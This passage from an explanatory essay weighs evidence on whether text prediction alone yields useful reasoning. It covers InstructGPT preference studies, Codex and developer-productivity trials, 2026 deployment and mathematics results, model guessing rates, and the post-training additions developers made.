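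A better prompt also closed part of the gap. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best text to put before a customer's request. With the winning prompt, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved the replies further, and reinforcement learning improved them again. Much of the customers' gain therefore did not depend on reinforcement learning.

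It would be a mistake to conclude that size hardly matters. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested both kinds of model on a task with a definite right answer, removing offensive words from a sentence as written feedback directed. These are the scores, in percent:

| Parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| About 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
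| About 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which contractors had preferred to the full GPT-3, almost always failed at the task. The full GPT-3 succeeded more than a third of the time, and instruction training did not improve its performance. This is only one task, but other results are consistent with it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

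People can prefer a less capable model because of what they ask it to do. Customers' prompts were mostly requests to write something (45.6%) or to suggest ideas (11.2%), and a small model that attempts such a task gives a better reply than a large one that writes another assignment instead. Only about 18% of prompts involved classification or question answering, the usual subjects of benchmarks. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of benchmark tasks, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the two resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Benchmark scores were a poor guide to what these customers wanted, and judging a model's reasoning by their preferences would be just as unreliable.

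So InstructGPT is good evidence that scale was not enough to make a convenient product, but weak evidence that it was not enough to produce ability. Even the largest InstructGPT made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody could predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused the second mistake by telling contractors to reward humility.

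OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, though customers could still choose the original GPT-3. Fortune (2022) reported that reviewers and test customers much preferred the new models, despite their slightly lower scores on some academic benchmarks.

### Codex and programmers' time

Codex, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a better test of whether prediction alone can produce something useful. To make Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*) took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters and continued next-token training on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, without rewards or human feedback. They then wrote 164 short programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass.

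GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training text included some code, solved 11.4%. The type of text evidently mattered more here than the size of the model, as it did for Minerva in mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a GPT model sped up training but gave no better final result than starting from random weights.

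Codex was much weaker at combining steps. When Chen and colleagues chained simple operations, such as converting a string to lower case and then removing every third character, each added operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The programmer can read a suggestion, run it and reject it, so a model that is usually wrong may still save time.

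In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 professional programmers to write a simple web server and gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. That group took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for the others, which is 56% less time. The confidence interval for that reduction ran from 21% to 89%, and some of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The task also suited Copilot, because web servers are common in public code and the programmers could run tests to see whether theirs worked.

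The saving can disappear when checking is harder. In 2025 the research group METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although those tools were far stronger than Codex. AI companies have since released much more capable agents, so the trial is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it shows that a model that can write code doesn't necessarily save its users time.

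### Deployed systems in late 2026

By October 2025, OpenAI's API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute (OpenAI, 2025). At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 4.5 billion words, as many as GPT-3 wrote in a day in 2021. The 2025 figure probably includes text that customers sent, so the true growth is somewhat smaller. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) gives the 2023 rate as 200 million tokens a minute. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products and introduces agents that take on continuing responsibilities instead of single requests.

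User numbers are good evidence that people find the systems worth using, but not that the systems reason, since much of the demand may still be for writing and ideas. Mathematics is better evidence of reasoning. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how, a few years ago, people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. In the second half of 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

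OpenAI's release of October 6 gives a better idea of how often such systems succeed. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The success rate was therefore about 9%, or 6% for full solutions. Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

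A system that fails on nine questions in ten would be useless for customer service, but it is valuable in mathematics because a proof can be checked, in many cases by a computer. Of the results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

A solution to an open problem may also have no practical use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering, but by too little to matter. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) nevertheless expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find new uses for them, some of practical value.

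Models are still unreliable at much easier tasks. The firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often, when a model doesn't give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

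These percentages exclude the questions a model answers correctly, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that most of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40 questions, while at 4% the second gives one or two. The models are equally accurate, but anyone using the first has to check far more.

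Text prediction encourages guessing, because web pages that pose a factual question usually go on to answer it. But all four models began with pretraining, and their guessing rates differ fifteenfold. The difference probably comes mostly from what their developers rewarded after pretraining, so learning from text does not seem to make frequent guessing unavoidable.

### What developers added to text prediction

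Today's products combine pretraining with several other ingredients. Each one departs from "text alone" in a different way:

| Addition | Are the data still only text? | Is the training still only prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Written demonstrations | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards based on people's preferences | Yes | No |
| Rewards for correct answers | Yes | No |
| Images | No | It can be |
| Tools, such as a search engine or a proof checker | Usually, but some of the text responds to the model's actions | Only if the model gets no reward for using them well |
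| Longer computation for each answer | Yes | Yes |

Longer computation accounts for a large part of the difference from GPT-3, though it changes neither the data nor the training. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's mathematical results took between 1 million and 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens. A base model can also produce many tokens, but it has not had the reinforcement learning that trains a model on long attempts.

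If "text alone" refers to the data, the success of deployed systems is some evidence that it can produce useful reasoning. Mathematics and programming are tasks in text, and most of the additions that improve performance on them also use text. Developers trained the leading products on images too, which makes those products an imperfect test. But they still misread pictures more often than they fail at reasoning in words, and the text-only GLM-5.3 does demanding technical work, so training on images is unlikely to explain their reasoning ability.

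If "text alone" refers to the training, the same success is much weaker evidence. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of its mathematical results, and no company offers a version of its product with the same pretraining but without reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the 372 problems a base model would have solved with the same number of tokens. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or makes existing ones dependable matters less to customers, because they need the dependable version either way.

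The best commercial evidence for prediction-only training comes from older models. Companies built products on the original GPT-3, and Codex offered suggestions that programmers could use, although neither model was trained with reinforcement learning. Both worked best where someone could quickly discard a bad output.

Raw base models are now rarely used in practice. Developers publish them mainly for other people to train further, and researchers study them. Some writers like them for fiction because their prose is more varied than a chatbot's. Programmers also use some open code models without further training to complete the line they are typing, since they want the model to continue the text.
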